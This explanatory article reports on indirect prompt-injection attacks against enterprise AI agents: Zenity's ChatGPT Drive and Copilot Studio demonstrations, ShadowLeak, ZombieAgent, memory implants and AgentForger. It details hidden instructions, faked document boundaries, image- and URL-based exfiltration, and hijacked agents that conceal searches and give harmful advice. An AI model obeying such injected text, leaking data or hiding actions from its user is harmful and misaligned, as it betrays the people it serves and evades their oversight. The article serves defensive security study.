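# Zero-click hijacking of enterprise AI agents shown at Black Hat and DEF CON 2025

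## What it means to hijack an AI agent without a click

On 6 August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity gave a talk, "AI Enterprise Compromise - 0click Exploit Methods", at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. They showed how an outsider could take control of a company's AI agents by placing text where the agents would read it. According to the abstract, Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), the attacker needed no login details for the company's systems. Zenity released more demonstrations during DEF CON, a hackers' convention in the same city that week. Bargury's newsletter of 8 August, *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), lists attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein, Google Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the programming tool Cursor, which was attacked through tickets it read from the issue tracker Jira.

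Bargury had attacked Microsoft's Copilot at the same conference a year earlier. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025), by a journalist who attended, reports that he opened with the last slide of the 2024 talk and said the products had changed but not improved. The main change was that assistants that used to read and answer could now also act.

AgentFlayer is Zenity's name for a set of attack chains, each a sequence of steps from the attacker's first message to the damage. The chains don't share a single flaw that one patch could close. TechSpot described AgentFlayer as one exploit against ChatGPT, an easy mistake to make because Zenity's research arm had published its ChatGPT attack under a title beginning with that word. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* correctly describes it as a series of chains against several products. A vendor's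 claim to have "fixed AgentFlayer" can therefore be true only of its own product.

Zenity sells software that monitors and controls AI agents. In the press release that announced the attacks, Zenity (2025) also advertised its conference booth and quoted its chief executive, Ben Kilger, presenting the company's platform as the answer to the problem. The company gains when customers think the danger is wide and the vendors' own protections are weak. This is a reason to read its adjectives and labels with some care, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because some vendors changed their products after Zenity reported the attacks. Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of Nvidia gave a similar diagnosis at the same conference, telling their audience to design every system on the assumption that such an attack will succeed, as SC Media reported.

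### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions, such as searching files, sending email or changing records. Ordinary software running in a loop around the model makes this possible.

First the software assembles the context, which is all the text, whoever wrote it, that the model receives before producing its next output. The context usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents that seem relevant. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to take an action such as running a search or opening a file. After a tool call, the software adds the result to the context and sends it back to the model. Answering one question may take several rounds, and each round can add text that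 neither the user nor the developer has read.

Two kinds of link supply most of that text in the products that Zenity attacked. The first is a connector, which lets an assistant use a person's account in another service, such as Google Drive. *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs' account of the ChatGPT attack, gives the example of a company that keeps its personnel manuals on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. An employee connects SharePoint to ChatGPT and asks a question instead of scrolling through the manuals. The second is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside data and tools. It lets users combine tools from different makers, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison regards as its main danger. Each tool may be harmless alone, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that no vendor can protect users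 from a combination they put together themselves.

### Orders inside an email

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software fetches ten messages and puts their text into the context along with the request. Nine are ordinary, but the tenth, from a stranger, contains a paragraph asking the assistant to find any password-reset messages in the inbox and forward them to an outside address.

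If the model acts on that paragraph, its next output is a tool call to search the inbox, which the software runs. Another tool call sends the messages out. The model then writes the summary, which is all the employee sees. The stranger can also hide the paragraph from human readers, for instance with white letters on a white background, because the software passes on the letters without their colour.

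This is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on systems including Bing's chatbot. Until then, most work on attacks of this kind had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead leave text on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. They named personal assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages as a likely target. The Las Vegas demonstrations used this class of attack, which was already two years old, but the products could now reach more company data and take more actions.

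People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse it with jailbreaking dismiss it as a matter of embarrassing chatbot answers.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell orders from material

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command. By typing part of a command into a form, a visitor could make the database run it. Websites can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

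Language models offer no such separation. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes from this that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program with high privileges carries out a request for someone with few.

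Developers label the parts of the context to show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give the user more authority than a web page. But the model also responds to the style of the text, which can outweigh the label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then gave the model text written the way users write but labelled as tool output. In one model, the classifier assigned this text an 87.6 percent probability of being user text and a 9.3 percent probability of being tool output.

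Attacks succeeded more often when this misreading was stronger. Ye and colleagues sorted 1,000 attempts to steal data through an agent by the degree of confusion they had measured, and the success rate rose from 2 percent in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest. That correlation could have another cause, but they also ran a more direct test on one type of injected text. When they changed its style but kept its argument the same, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

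*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models (2026)* offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in current designs. The proof applies only to models that represent instructions and data in the same space, with nothing outside the model to keep them separate, and it does not estimate how often an attack will work.

How often an agent obeys injected instructions varies greatly with the model and the injected text. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a plain injected order to upload a secret file. Most models complied in 0 to 2 percent of runs, and one complied in 26 percent. When the injected text was more elaborate, all of the models complied in 56 to 70 percent of runs.

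The models in that test mostly ignored a crude injected order. This is less reassuring than it would be for an accidental fault, because an attacker can easily rephrase the order and try again. Willison remarks that a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks would count as a failure in web security. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler has already found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August 2026, OpenAI still described prompt injection as an area of active research. That month, Zenity returned to Black Hat with attacks on AI-enabled browsers, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

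### What an attacker needs besides the injection

An injected instruction does little harm if the agent has nothing worth stealing or no way to send it anywhere. Exfiltration, moving data from the victim's systems to a place the attacker controls, requires a way in for the attacker's text, access to something valuable, and a way out. Willison published this analysis on 16 June 2025, seven weeks before the Black Hat talk, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta".

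In the email example, an attacker can reach the agent through the inbox, which also holds the valuable data, and can get that data out through the agent's permission to send mail. A single email tool is therefore enough for the attack. Willison cites a similar case in the MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service. That server could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also open private code and publish proposed changes containing the private material.

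Stolen data often leaves by a route that is harder to spot than a sent email. If a chat window loads images from the web, an attacker can make the model write an image URL that contains the data. The user's browser then requests the image and sends the data to whoever runs the server at that address. A link containing the data can also work if the user clicks it. In most of the earlier cases Willison had collected, vendors responded by blocking the route the data took, which left the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before.

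On 9 August, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (2025), Willison applied the analysis to Zenity's attack on Cursor and repeated the only remedy he knows, which is to remove one of the three conditions. Removing any of them makes an agent less useful. An email assistant that isn't allowed to read messages from strangers is of little use, and one that isn't allowed to read private messages is of even less.

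Willison's three conditions describe theft, but an attacker may have other aims. Corrupting data, for example, doesn't require a way to send data out. In the Salesforce demonstration, the injected text caused the agent to change customers' email addresses in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. For that, the attacker needed a way to inject text and an agent with permission to edit records. A company that has blocked every outward route from its agent may still find its records altered, or its staff acting on a false answer. David C advises developers to assume that an injection can do anything an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, a rule that covers these cases as well.

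### Zero-click and one-click

Zenity's headline claim was that many of its attacks were "0click", a term the company's own material uses in two senses. In the stricter sense, the victim does nothing at all. The press release uses this sense when it says the AgentFlayer chains work "without requiring any user action". But the Black Hat abstract says that some of the attacks need one bad click, and *AgentFlayer*, Zenity's web page on the findings, limits the claim of no user action to "several scenarios".

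The looser meaning comes from Bargury, whose *Pwn the Enterprise* calls an attack 0click when the user can do nothing tangible to protect themselves, and 1click when the user has to perform one ill-advised action. In this sense, the victim of a zero-click attack may still do something, as long as it is harmless, routine and not something a sensible person would recognise as risky. A one-click attack succeeds only if the victim takes a harmful step, such as following a phishing link.

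If the company's agent processes the stranger's email on arrival, without anyone prompting it, the attack is zero-click in the strict sense. If the attack starts when the employee asks for a summary, it is zero-click only in Bargury's sense. If the injected text can only put a false link into the summary, the attack is one-click, because the employee still has to click the link.

Tools let an attack work without a click, because a hijacked agent that can send email or edit a database can do damage without the user's help. Zenity Labs' *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits* observes that almost all attacks on older assistants, which mostly retrieved documents and answered questions, were one-click. A hijacked assistant could mislead its user but relied on the user to do the damage, unless the chat window loaded pictures.

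Zenity has since kept to the looser usage. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes a Zenity attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, as 0-click, although it begins when the user asks the agent to do a routine task such as accepting a calendar invitation. By contrast, a flaw that Zenity found in OpenAI's Workspace Agents is one-click by any definition, because the victim has to follow a link in a phishing email, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

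Both meanings are useful. Bargury's helps a company judge whether it can train its staff to avoid the attack. Warnings about strange links do at least some good, but a company can't sensibly tell employees to stop asking for summaries of their email. The strict meaning is more informative about the attacker's position. An attacker can choose when to launch an attack that runs on arrival and repeat it at will, but has to wait for the victim if the attack depends on a routine request.

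## ChatGPT connected to Google Drive

Zenity's attack on ChatGPT targeted API keys. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends to an online service to get access, much as a person types a password. Anyone who copies the key can usually use the service as the key's owner, and may be able to read the owner's data or run up charges on their account. In the demonstration, the victim had saved some keys in Google Drive and connected that Drive to ChatGPT.

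### From a hidden paragraph to the keys

Zenity Labs added a paragraph in white type one pixel high to a harmless-looking document. A person could not see the text, but ChatGPT could read it. In the attack, the victim uploads the file and asks ChatGPT for a summary.

The hidden paragraph tells ChatGPT to skip the summary and search the connected Drive for API keys. ChatGPT tends to avoid handling secrets, so the researchers added a story about a developer who will miss a deadline without the keys. They also imitated the markers that show where an uploaded document ends, so that the order seemed to come from outside the document. A year later, Ye and colleagues measured this kind of confusion about where text comes from.

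ChatGPT then makes a tool call to search the Drive. It needs no further permission because the victim granted access when setting up the connector. The software adds the matching text, including the keys, to the context. ChatGPT's answer then contains an image address ending in the keys instead of a summary. When the chat window loads the image, it sends the keys to the attacker. The hidden paragraph also includes an instruction not to mention the search, so the victim sees only a short reply and a picture.

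Zenity Labs names GitHub, SharePoint and OneDrive as further targets, since an attacker would only have to tell ChatGPT to search there instead. Its write-up demonstrates the theft only from Google Drive.

### How loading an image can carry data out

A web page usually contains the addresses of its pictures, and the browser fetches each picture from the server at that address. Suppose a weather service offers a map whose address ends in "?city=Leeds". When the browser fetches the map, it sends the whole address to the server, so the weather service learns that someone wants the weather in Leeds, even if that person hasn't clicked on anything. Most servers also log each address they receive.

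ChatGPT's chat window works in the same way. The model formats its answers in Markdown, a notation in which an image is written as an address with some punctuation around it. To display the image, the window fetches whatever is at that address. If the address ends in an API key instead of the name of a city, the server logs the key. The image can be anything, and in the demonstration listed in *Pwn the Enterprise*, it was a single transparent pixel.

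Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported this route to OpenAI in the spring of 2023, more than two years before the Black Hat talk. He reported the same problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which fixed it that May with a rule that generally stopped browsers from loading images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI took until December 2023 to add a more permissive fix, a check called url_safe.

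### url_safe and the trusted host

Before ChatGPT displays an image, it sends the image's address to url_safe, an OpenAI service that checks whether the address is safe. If it isn't, the app doesn't fetch the image. At first, OpenAI built the check only into the website. The iPhone app lacked it, and so did the Android and macOS apps that OpenAI released in 2024, according to Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on Embrace The Red.

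In their first attempt, Zenity's researchers pointed the image at Beeceptor, a service that gives anyone a test server for receiving requests. The url_safe check rejected the address, so the image didn't load and the keys didn't leak.

They then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service. ChatGPT displayed images from there because their addresses passed the url_safe check. Azure customers can turn on logging for the files they store, which records every request, including whatever follows the question mark in the address. When the victim's app fetched the image, the attacker read the keys in the log of an ordinary customer account.

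The check was weak because it judged an address by its host. A large cloud host is reputable, but anyone can become a customer, and some customers are attackers.

Rehberger had found the same gap earlier. He reported several ways to bypass url_safe to OpenAI in October 2024, and some still worked when he wrote *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* for Embrace The Red. He explains that an attacker needs a site that url_safe accepts, a way to send data to that site in a request, and a way to see what the site received. He found two suitable domains, one belonging to Microsoft and one to the Apache software project. He used Azure storage to extract a user's recent chat history, which ChatGPT includes in the context of new conversations. He asked OpenAI to publish its list of trusted domains and to let companies set their own.

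Zenity Labs credits Rehberger with the image route, though not with the Azure bypass. Zenity's attack was new in using the connector to make ChatGPT fetch secrets from another service, whereas Rehberger's demonstration took data already in ChatGPT's context. Rehberger had warned in the post describing that demonstration that an attacker could pull more data into the chat through tool calls.

### Uploading a file or being sent one

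Zenity's write-up and Bargury's talk differ on how the document reaches ChatGPT. In the write-up, the victim uploads it. An outside attacker has to get a file to someone and hope that person asks ChatGPT about it. A disloyal employee is more likely to succeed, as Zenity Labs points out, and could add hidden text to many of the long, dull shared documents that colleagues like to have summarised.

Bargury's *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack with fewer requirements, in which the attacker needs only the victim's email address. According to The Decoder, the attacker could share a document with the victim, which would then appear in the victim's Drive. When the victim later asks ChatGPT for something harmless, such as a summary of a recent meeting, ChatGPT would search the Drive, find the planted document and follow its hidden instructions. The victim would not have to open the file or even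 know about it.

Sharing is the more worrying route, because a company can at least tell its staff not to upload files from strangers. It is also less well documented. It works only if ChatGPT's search picks up the attacker's document, and Bargury gives no figure for how often that happens. The Decoder writes that the victim needed to take no action, but its example starts with a request to ChatGPT. Both routes are zero-click only in Bargury's looser sense.

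Some press coverage went further than Zenity's own account. Ynet's *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* reported a full account takeover, which normally means the attacker can log in as the victim. Bargury claims control of the victim's ChatGPT, which then acts with the victim's access. Changing a password wouldn't end that control. The Jerusalem Post reported that the attacker gained access to past and future conversations, while Bargury described access to the current conversation and any future one. Past conversations were not necessarily safe, given what Rehberger had extracted.

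### Planted memories

An attacker can control future conversations through ChatGPT's memory, a feature that saves notes about the user and adds them to the context of later chats. ChatGPT saves these notes by making a tool call, so injected text can make it save a note that the attacker wrote. ChatGPT will then keep adding that note to new chats, even after the victim has closed the original document.

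Bargury's newsletter lists two demonstrations of this. In one, the victim asks for code and ChatGPT recommends a malicious library (a package of ready-made code that programmers add to their projects). In the other, ChatGPT persuades the victim to do something foolish. Neither attack sends data out of the victim's systems, so checking image addresses doesn't stop them. But they do damage only if the victim follows ChatGPT's advice, which the theft of the keys did not require.

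Rehberger had worked out the technique a year earlier. In May 2024 he showed OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. The next month he sent a more alarming version, which he called SpAIware. A web page planted a memory telling ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its answers, whose address contained the conversation. From then on, everything the user and ChatGPT wrote in every new chat went to the attacker's server. He demonstrated it on the macOS app, one of the apps OpenAI had released without an effective url_safe check.

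OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the macOS app closed the image route, but Embrace The Red warned at the time that a website or document could still plant arbitrary memories. Zenity used this remaining weakness for the implants it showed eleven months later.

### What OpenAI fixed in 2025

OpenAI paid Zenity a $1,111 bounty. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury lists the report as fixed and adds that the injection his team used no longer works.

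That claim is narrower than it may seem. OpenAI could have made this injection fail by training the model to refuse it, adding a classifier to detect it, or blocking images from Azure. Only the last would also have stopped the same theft with differently worded instructions. Bargury doesn't say which change OpenAI made. The Decoder is similarly cautious, reporting that OpenAI quickly patched the specific vulnerabilities. The Jerusalem Post calls the flaw fully patched, which nothing in Bargury's text supports.

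Rehberger noticed that the url_safe check was no longer visible in the app, which suggested that OpenAI was reworking it. He asked the company about this several times over a month and got no update before he published.

### ShadowLeak

The security company Radware found a way to get data out of ChatGPT without any image appearing on the victim's screen. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and connected accounts before it writes a report. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to a victim who has connected Gmail, then waits for the victim to ask for a report on the day's messages.

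In Radware's test, the inbox also held a genuine HR email with an employee's name and home address. The attacker's email told the agent to look the employee up on a supposedly official compliance site by opening a URL that ended in those details. The agent opened the URL, which sent the details to the attacker.

ShadowLeak's request comes from Deep Research's browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so it doesn't pass through the company's network. In Zenity's attack, the victim's device requested the image, so the company's security software had some chance of noticing. Radware also saw no equivalent of url_safe, so the attacker didn't need to find a trusted host with readable logs.

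Direct orders to send the data failed, and so did orders that posed as a request from the user. The agent treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. Radware's researchers made progress by learning which tools the agent had and reading the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. The attack became reliable when they had the agent convert the personal details into a coded string before sending them, supposedly to keep them secure. According to Radware, the layer handling the outgoing request then received a harmless-looking string instead of a readable name and address.

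Radware claims that the finished attack worked in 100 percent of its repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a 50 percent success rate in testing for an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email it quotes has the same wording as the one Radware published. Neither company gives the number of runs. Both figures may be right, since Radware had several versions of the email and published only one as an example. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who can send another email the next day.

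Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, around the time Zenity presented in Las Vegas, but didn't tell Radware or acknowledge the flaw until 3 September. Radware made it public on 18 September.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. It could still open a link exactly as it found it, but would not add anything to the end. This looked like a good defense against both Zenity's attack and ShadowLeak, which had relied on ChatGPT attaching stolen data to an address.

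Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* gives ChatGPT a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit. To leak a name, ChatGPT opens the address for each letter in turn, and the attacker reads the name from the server's log. This doesn't break the rule, because ChatGPT opens each address exactly as supplied.

Gregory Schwartzman's *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) had already used a similar idea to leak data from ChatGPT one character at a time. Each prompt could leak only ten characters because ChatGPT would open no more than ten addresses. Schwartzman predicted that attackers and defenders would keep countering each other for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary links.

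Radware also made the attack persist. By then, OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connectors. ChatGPT could no longer use memory in a chat after using a connector, and it wouldn't open an attacker's links if they came from a memory. But it could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware used an uploaded file to plant a memory instructing ChatGPT to find a certain email from the attacker before answering any message and to follow the instructions in it. The links were in the email, so the ban on links from memory didn't apply. Radware planted a second rule that made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Radware also altered a user's medical history in ChatGPT's memory, after which ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice.

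A further variant could spread from one victim to others. The email contained instructions for ChatGPT to send the addresses it found in the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then sent the same malicious email to each of them. The attack would still only work on a new victim once they asked ChatGPT to do something with their email.

Radware calls the email version zero-click and the version with an uploaded file one-click, whereas Zenity had called an attack by uploaded file 0click.

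OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, nearly twelve weeks after the report. Radware doesn't say what the fix was. The trade publication eWeek covered the attack in January in *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026).

### Checking exact addresses

Later that month, Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell explained OpenAI's new approach to links in the company's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). They concede that a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at the attacker's. They give equal weight to the risk that a strict list will produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

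OpenAI now checks the whole address against an index of public web pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

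This deals with the Azure bypass much better than url_safe did. The attacker's image may be on a reputable host, but no crawler will have recorded its URL with a particular victim's API key appended. It is less clear whether this stops ZombieAgent, which leaked the secret through the order in which ChatGPT opened a set of URLs. Each URL stood for one letter and contained nothing about the victim. The guarantee in the post covers only quiet leaks "through the URL itself", and the post doesn't discuss leaks through a sequence of URLs.

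In March, Spânu and Shadwell added that the mechanism, which they call Safe Url, also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the gap that ShadowLeak had used. They say it is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. They write in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* that most attacks they know of fail because the model refuses, but that filters for incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks. OpenAI therefore aims to limit the damage when the model is fooled, much as a company caps the refunds a support worker may give because some customers will lie.

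Rehberger, who had waited almost three years for this, welcomed the technical paper behind the new check and its openness.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's other measure is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes or restricts some ChatGPT features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for people such as executives and security teams. OpenAI offered it first to organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it to personal and small business accounts in June. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research and stops ChatGPT from showing images in its answers.

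These limits don't depend on the model detecting an attack. They would have removed the image that Zenity's attack needed, the agent that ShadowLeak hijacked and the live web requests that ZombieAgent used. They also remove much of what makes a connected assistant useful, and OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, however, it doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* leaves administrators to decide which apps and actions are safe. The setting also leaves memory unchanged and doesn't keep injected instructions out of uploaded files, so an attacker could still try to plant a memory that recommends a malicious library, as Bargury did. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and mentions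 newly discovered techniques as one remaining risk.

OpenAI now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features it considers exposed. In *Elevated Risk labels*, it says the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks that some of these features bring, especially prompt injection.

### AgentForger

Zenity returned to ChatGPT in June 2026 with an attack on Workspace Agents, which employees create by describing in ordinary language what they want an agent to do. These agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that a link to the page for building agents could contain the description. When an employee clicked such a link, the page submitted the description automatically, as if the employee had typed it.

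This is a new version of cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw in which a link or page makes a logged-in person's browser send a command the person never intended. Here the command was to build an agent. ChatGPT received the instructions as if the user had sent them, so the attacker didn't have to hide anything in a document. The link also led to the real ChatGPT site, so an employee who checked the address would have found nothing wrong.

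The attack needed a logged-in employee who could use Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) claims that any organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed. That is a little broad, though most of these organisations probably had an employee who met the conditions.

After the click, the builder created the agent and attached the services the employee had connected. It then changed the agent's settings so that it could send email without approval, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. At each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for new instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results.

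Zenity then gave the agent a series of tasks, which Zenity Labs describes in a second post. The agent mapped the organisation's people and projects. It found a term sheet for an acquisition, a board presentation about planned job cuts, a list of employees with their pay, and passwords in Slack. It also sent colleagues a Teams message from the employee's account, with a link to a fake login page. Zenity could keep giving this agent new orders indefinitely, whereas the Drive attack of 2025 had taken one kind of secret in one conversation.

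OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it on 4 June, and Zenity disclosed it on 23 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions and had detected no abuse. Removing it is simpler than training a model to ignore malicious instructions in documents, and it blocks attacks through that part of the link however they are worded. But Zenity Labs had identified a second cause. The builder let the text that gave an agent its instructions also turn off the requirement for human approval. Neither Zenity nor TechRadar reports that OpenAI has changed this.

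## A customer service agent built in Copilot Studio

Zenity's attack on a customer service agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio was zero-click in the strict sense, because no employee had to do anything. The attacker just emailed a customer service address. The agent read the email on arrival and sent company data back to the attacker. The attacks on ChatGPT worked only after an employee asked for a summary or clicked a link.

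Copilot Studio lets people build AI agents without writing code. The builder describes the agent's job in ordinary language, then gives it tools and knowledge sources, such as files it can search. Microsoft (2026) explains that a component called the orchestrator can make a new plan for each incoming message, choosing which tools and sources to use and in what order. The message's text therefore influences what the agent does next.

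In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Clients emailed their requests to a shared inbox. The agent looked up each client's earlier projects, worked out which consultant should handle the request and emailed that consultant the background. Zenity Labs built and attacked a simplified replica of the agent, not McKinsey's live system.

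The replica had a file showing which employee looked after each customer account, a tool for retrieving records from a Salesforce CRM, and a tool for sending email. It was supposed to forward each request to the right employee along with the customer's details. SC Media reported that McKinsey's original agent also had access to Salesforce records, but according to Zenity Labs, the original used various databases, which the replica replaced with Salesforce. Zenity Labs also claims that McKinsey let any email trigger its agent. Its only cited source for the original's design is Microsoft's promotional video, which is unlikely to show every check McKinsey had placed on incoming email.

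The test is much better evidence about Copilot Studio than about McKinsey. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, and the set-up was not unusual. *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft workshop for beginners, teaches people to build an agent that starts when a new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox.

### How an email starts the agent

A Copilot Studio agent can have an event trigger, a rule that starts the agent when something happens elsewhere, such as a table changing or an email arriving. Microsoft promoted triggers as a way to create fully autonomous agents that work in the background. When the event occurs, a connector sends the agent information about it, which Microsoft calls the payload.

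According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent then follows its author's instructions together with any "instructions sent through the trigger payload". Builders can edit the payload and may legitimately put instructions there. But when the event is an email, the payload can also contain whatever the sender wrote, and the model may follow instructions in that text too.

A customer service inbox usually has to accept mail from strangers, so anyone who finds the address can trigger the agent as often as they like. No employee sees the request before the agent acts on it. An employee who asks ChatGPT for a summary might notice an odd answer, but the customer service agent sends its answer to the attacker.

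The stranger may also gain the builder's access. Microsoft explains in *Add an event trigger* that a triggered agent uses its builder's credentials, and that builders see a warning about this before they publish one. If the builder can open the whole customer database, an agent connected to it under the builder's account may be able to do so too.

Zenity Labs advises builders to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. This would suit an inbox for established clients, but not a company that wants to hear from new customers. Even with established clients, the mail system would have to catch forged senders, and an attacker who had broken into a client's mailbox could still trigger the agent.

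### Finding out what the agent can reach

An attacker first has to find out which inboxes an agent reads. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes Zenity's work as a case study. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, describes one method. The attacker collects support addresses from a company's website and sends them emails instructing any agent to reply to a different address. A reply at that address shows that an agent reads the inbox and follows injected instructions.

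ATLAS lists these as steps the researchers took. But Zenity had built the target and already knew its address, and Zenity's own account begins after the attacker has found the inbox. The search is plausible, but Zenity could not use a replica to test how well it would work against real companies.

The next stage was discovery, in which the attacker learns what the agent has access to. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who describes this stage in *A Copilot Studio Story* (2025), disguised his injection as a correction, pretending that the text belonged to the agent's own instructions and had ended up in the email by mistake. Zenity used a very similar trick against ChatGPT.

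Sharbat asked the agent to name its knowledge sources and gave an address for the reply. The agent wrote back with the name of the customer file. He then sent a nearly identical email asking what tools the agent had, and it replied with a list that included the tools for sending email and retrieving Salesforce records. The list also contained an internal tool that Copilot Studio agents use to search their knowledge sources.

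Sharbat presents the internal tool as a surprise discovery from the email about tools, but his previous email had already used its name. He must have learned it earlier, so the published sequence is probably a tidied version of a longer series of tests. A real attacker could learn the name just as easily by building an agent in Copilot Studio and questioning it in private.

A file's name is rarely much of a secret, but it lets an attacker ask for that exact file and tell the agent which tool to use, instead of hoping the agent will pick the right one. ATLAS lists the discovery of an agent's tools as a separate technique. PromptRiskDB explains that a list of these tools can reveal what data the agent can reach and how that data could be taken out, which helps an attacker choose the agents most worth attacking.

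### Getting the customer records out

Sharbat then named the customer file in an email and asked the agent to include its contents in the reply. A few seconds later, the whole file arrived in the attacker's inbox. In another email, he told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send those too. The agent sent dozens of complete records, as many as would fit into one message.

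The customer file had only about 10 rows because this was a test. Zenity Labs estimates that an agent could leak about 100 rows in one message. At that rate, leaking a hypothetical file of 10,000 rows would take 100 emails, or about 17 minutes if each exchange took ten seconds. This assumes that the agent would start each batch where the last one ended and that nothing limited the number of replies. Zenity does not report testing either assumption.

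Zenity Labs also claims that the attacker took the company's "entire CRM", and the ATLAS entry describes the agent retrieving every record. That may be true of a small test database. For a company with a million customer records, the demonstration suggests only that an attacker could take dozens of records per email until someone noticed.

Getting the data out was much easier than it had been with ChatGPT. The replica already had a tool for sending email, and the model chose both the recipient and the text, so the attacker only had to ask for a reply. ATLAS has an entry for this method too, in which an attacker hides stolen data in the inputs of a legitimate tool. According to PromptRiskDB, it also works with tools that edit documents or update CRM records, if the attacker can read the result.

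The replica only needed to email colleagues to do its job. If its email tool had accepted only company addresses, the agent could still have forwarded every request, but no injected instruction could have made that tool send the file to an outsider. This would have been a hard boundary, because ordinary software would have enforced it whatever the model decided. An agent that has to answer customers can't have the same limit, and allowing it to email only the original sender wouldn't stop this attack, because the sender is the attacker.

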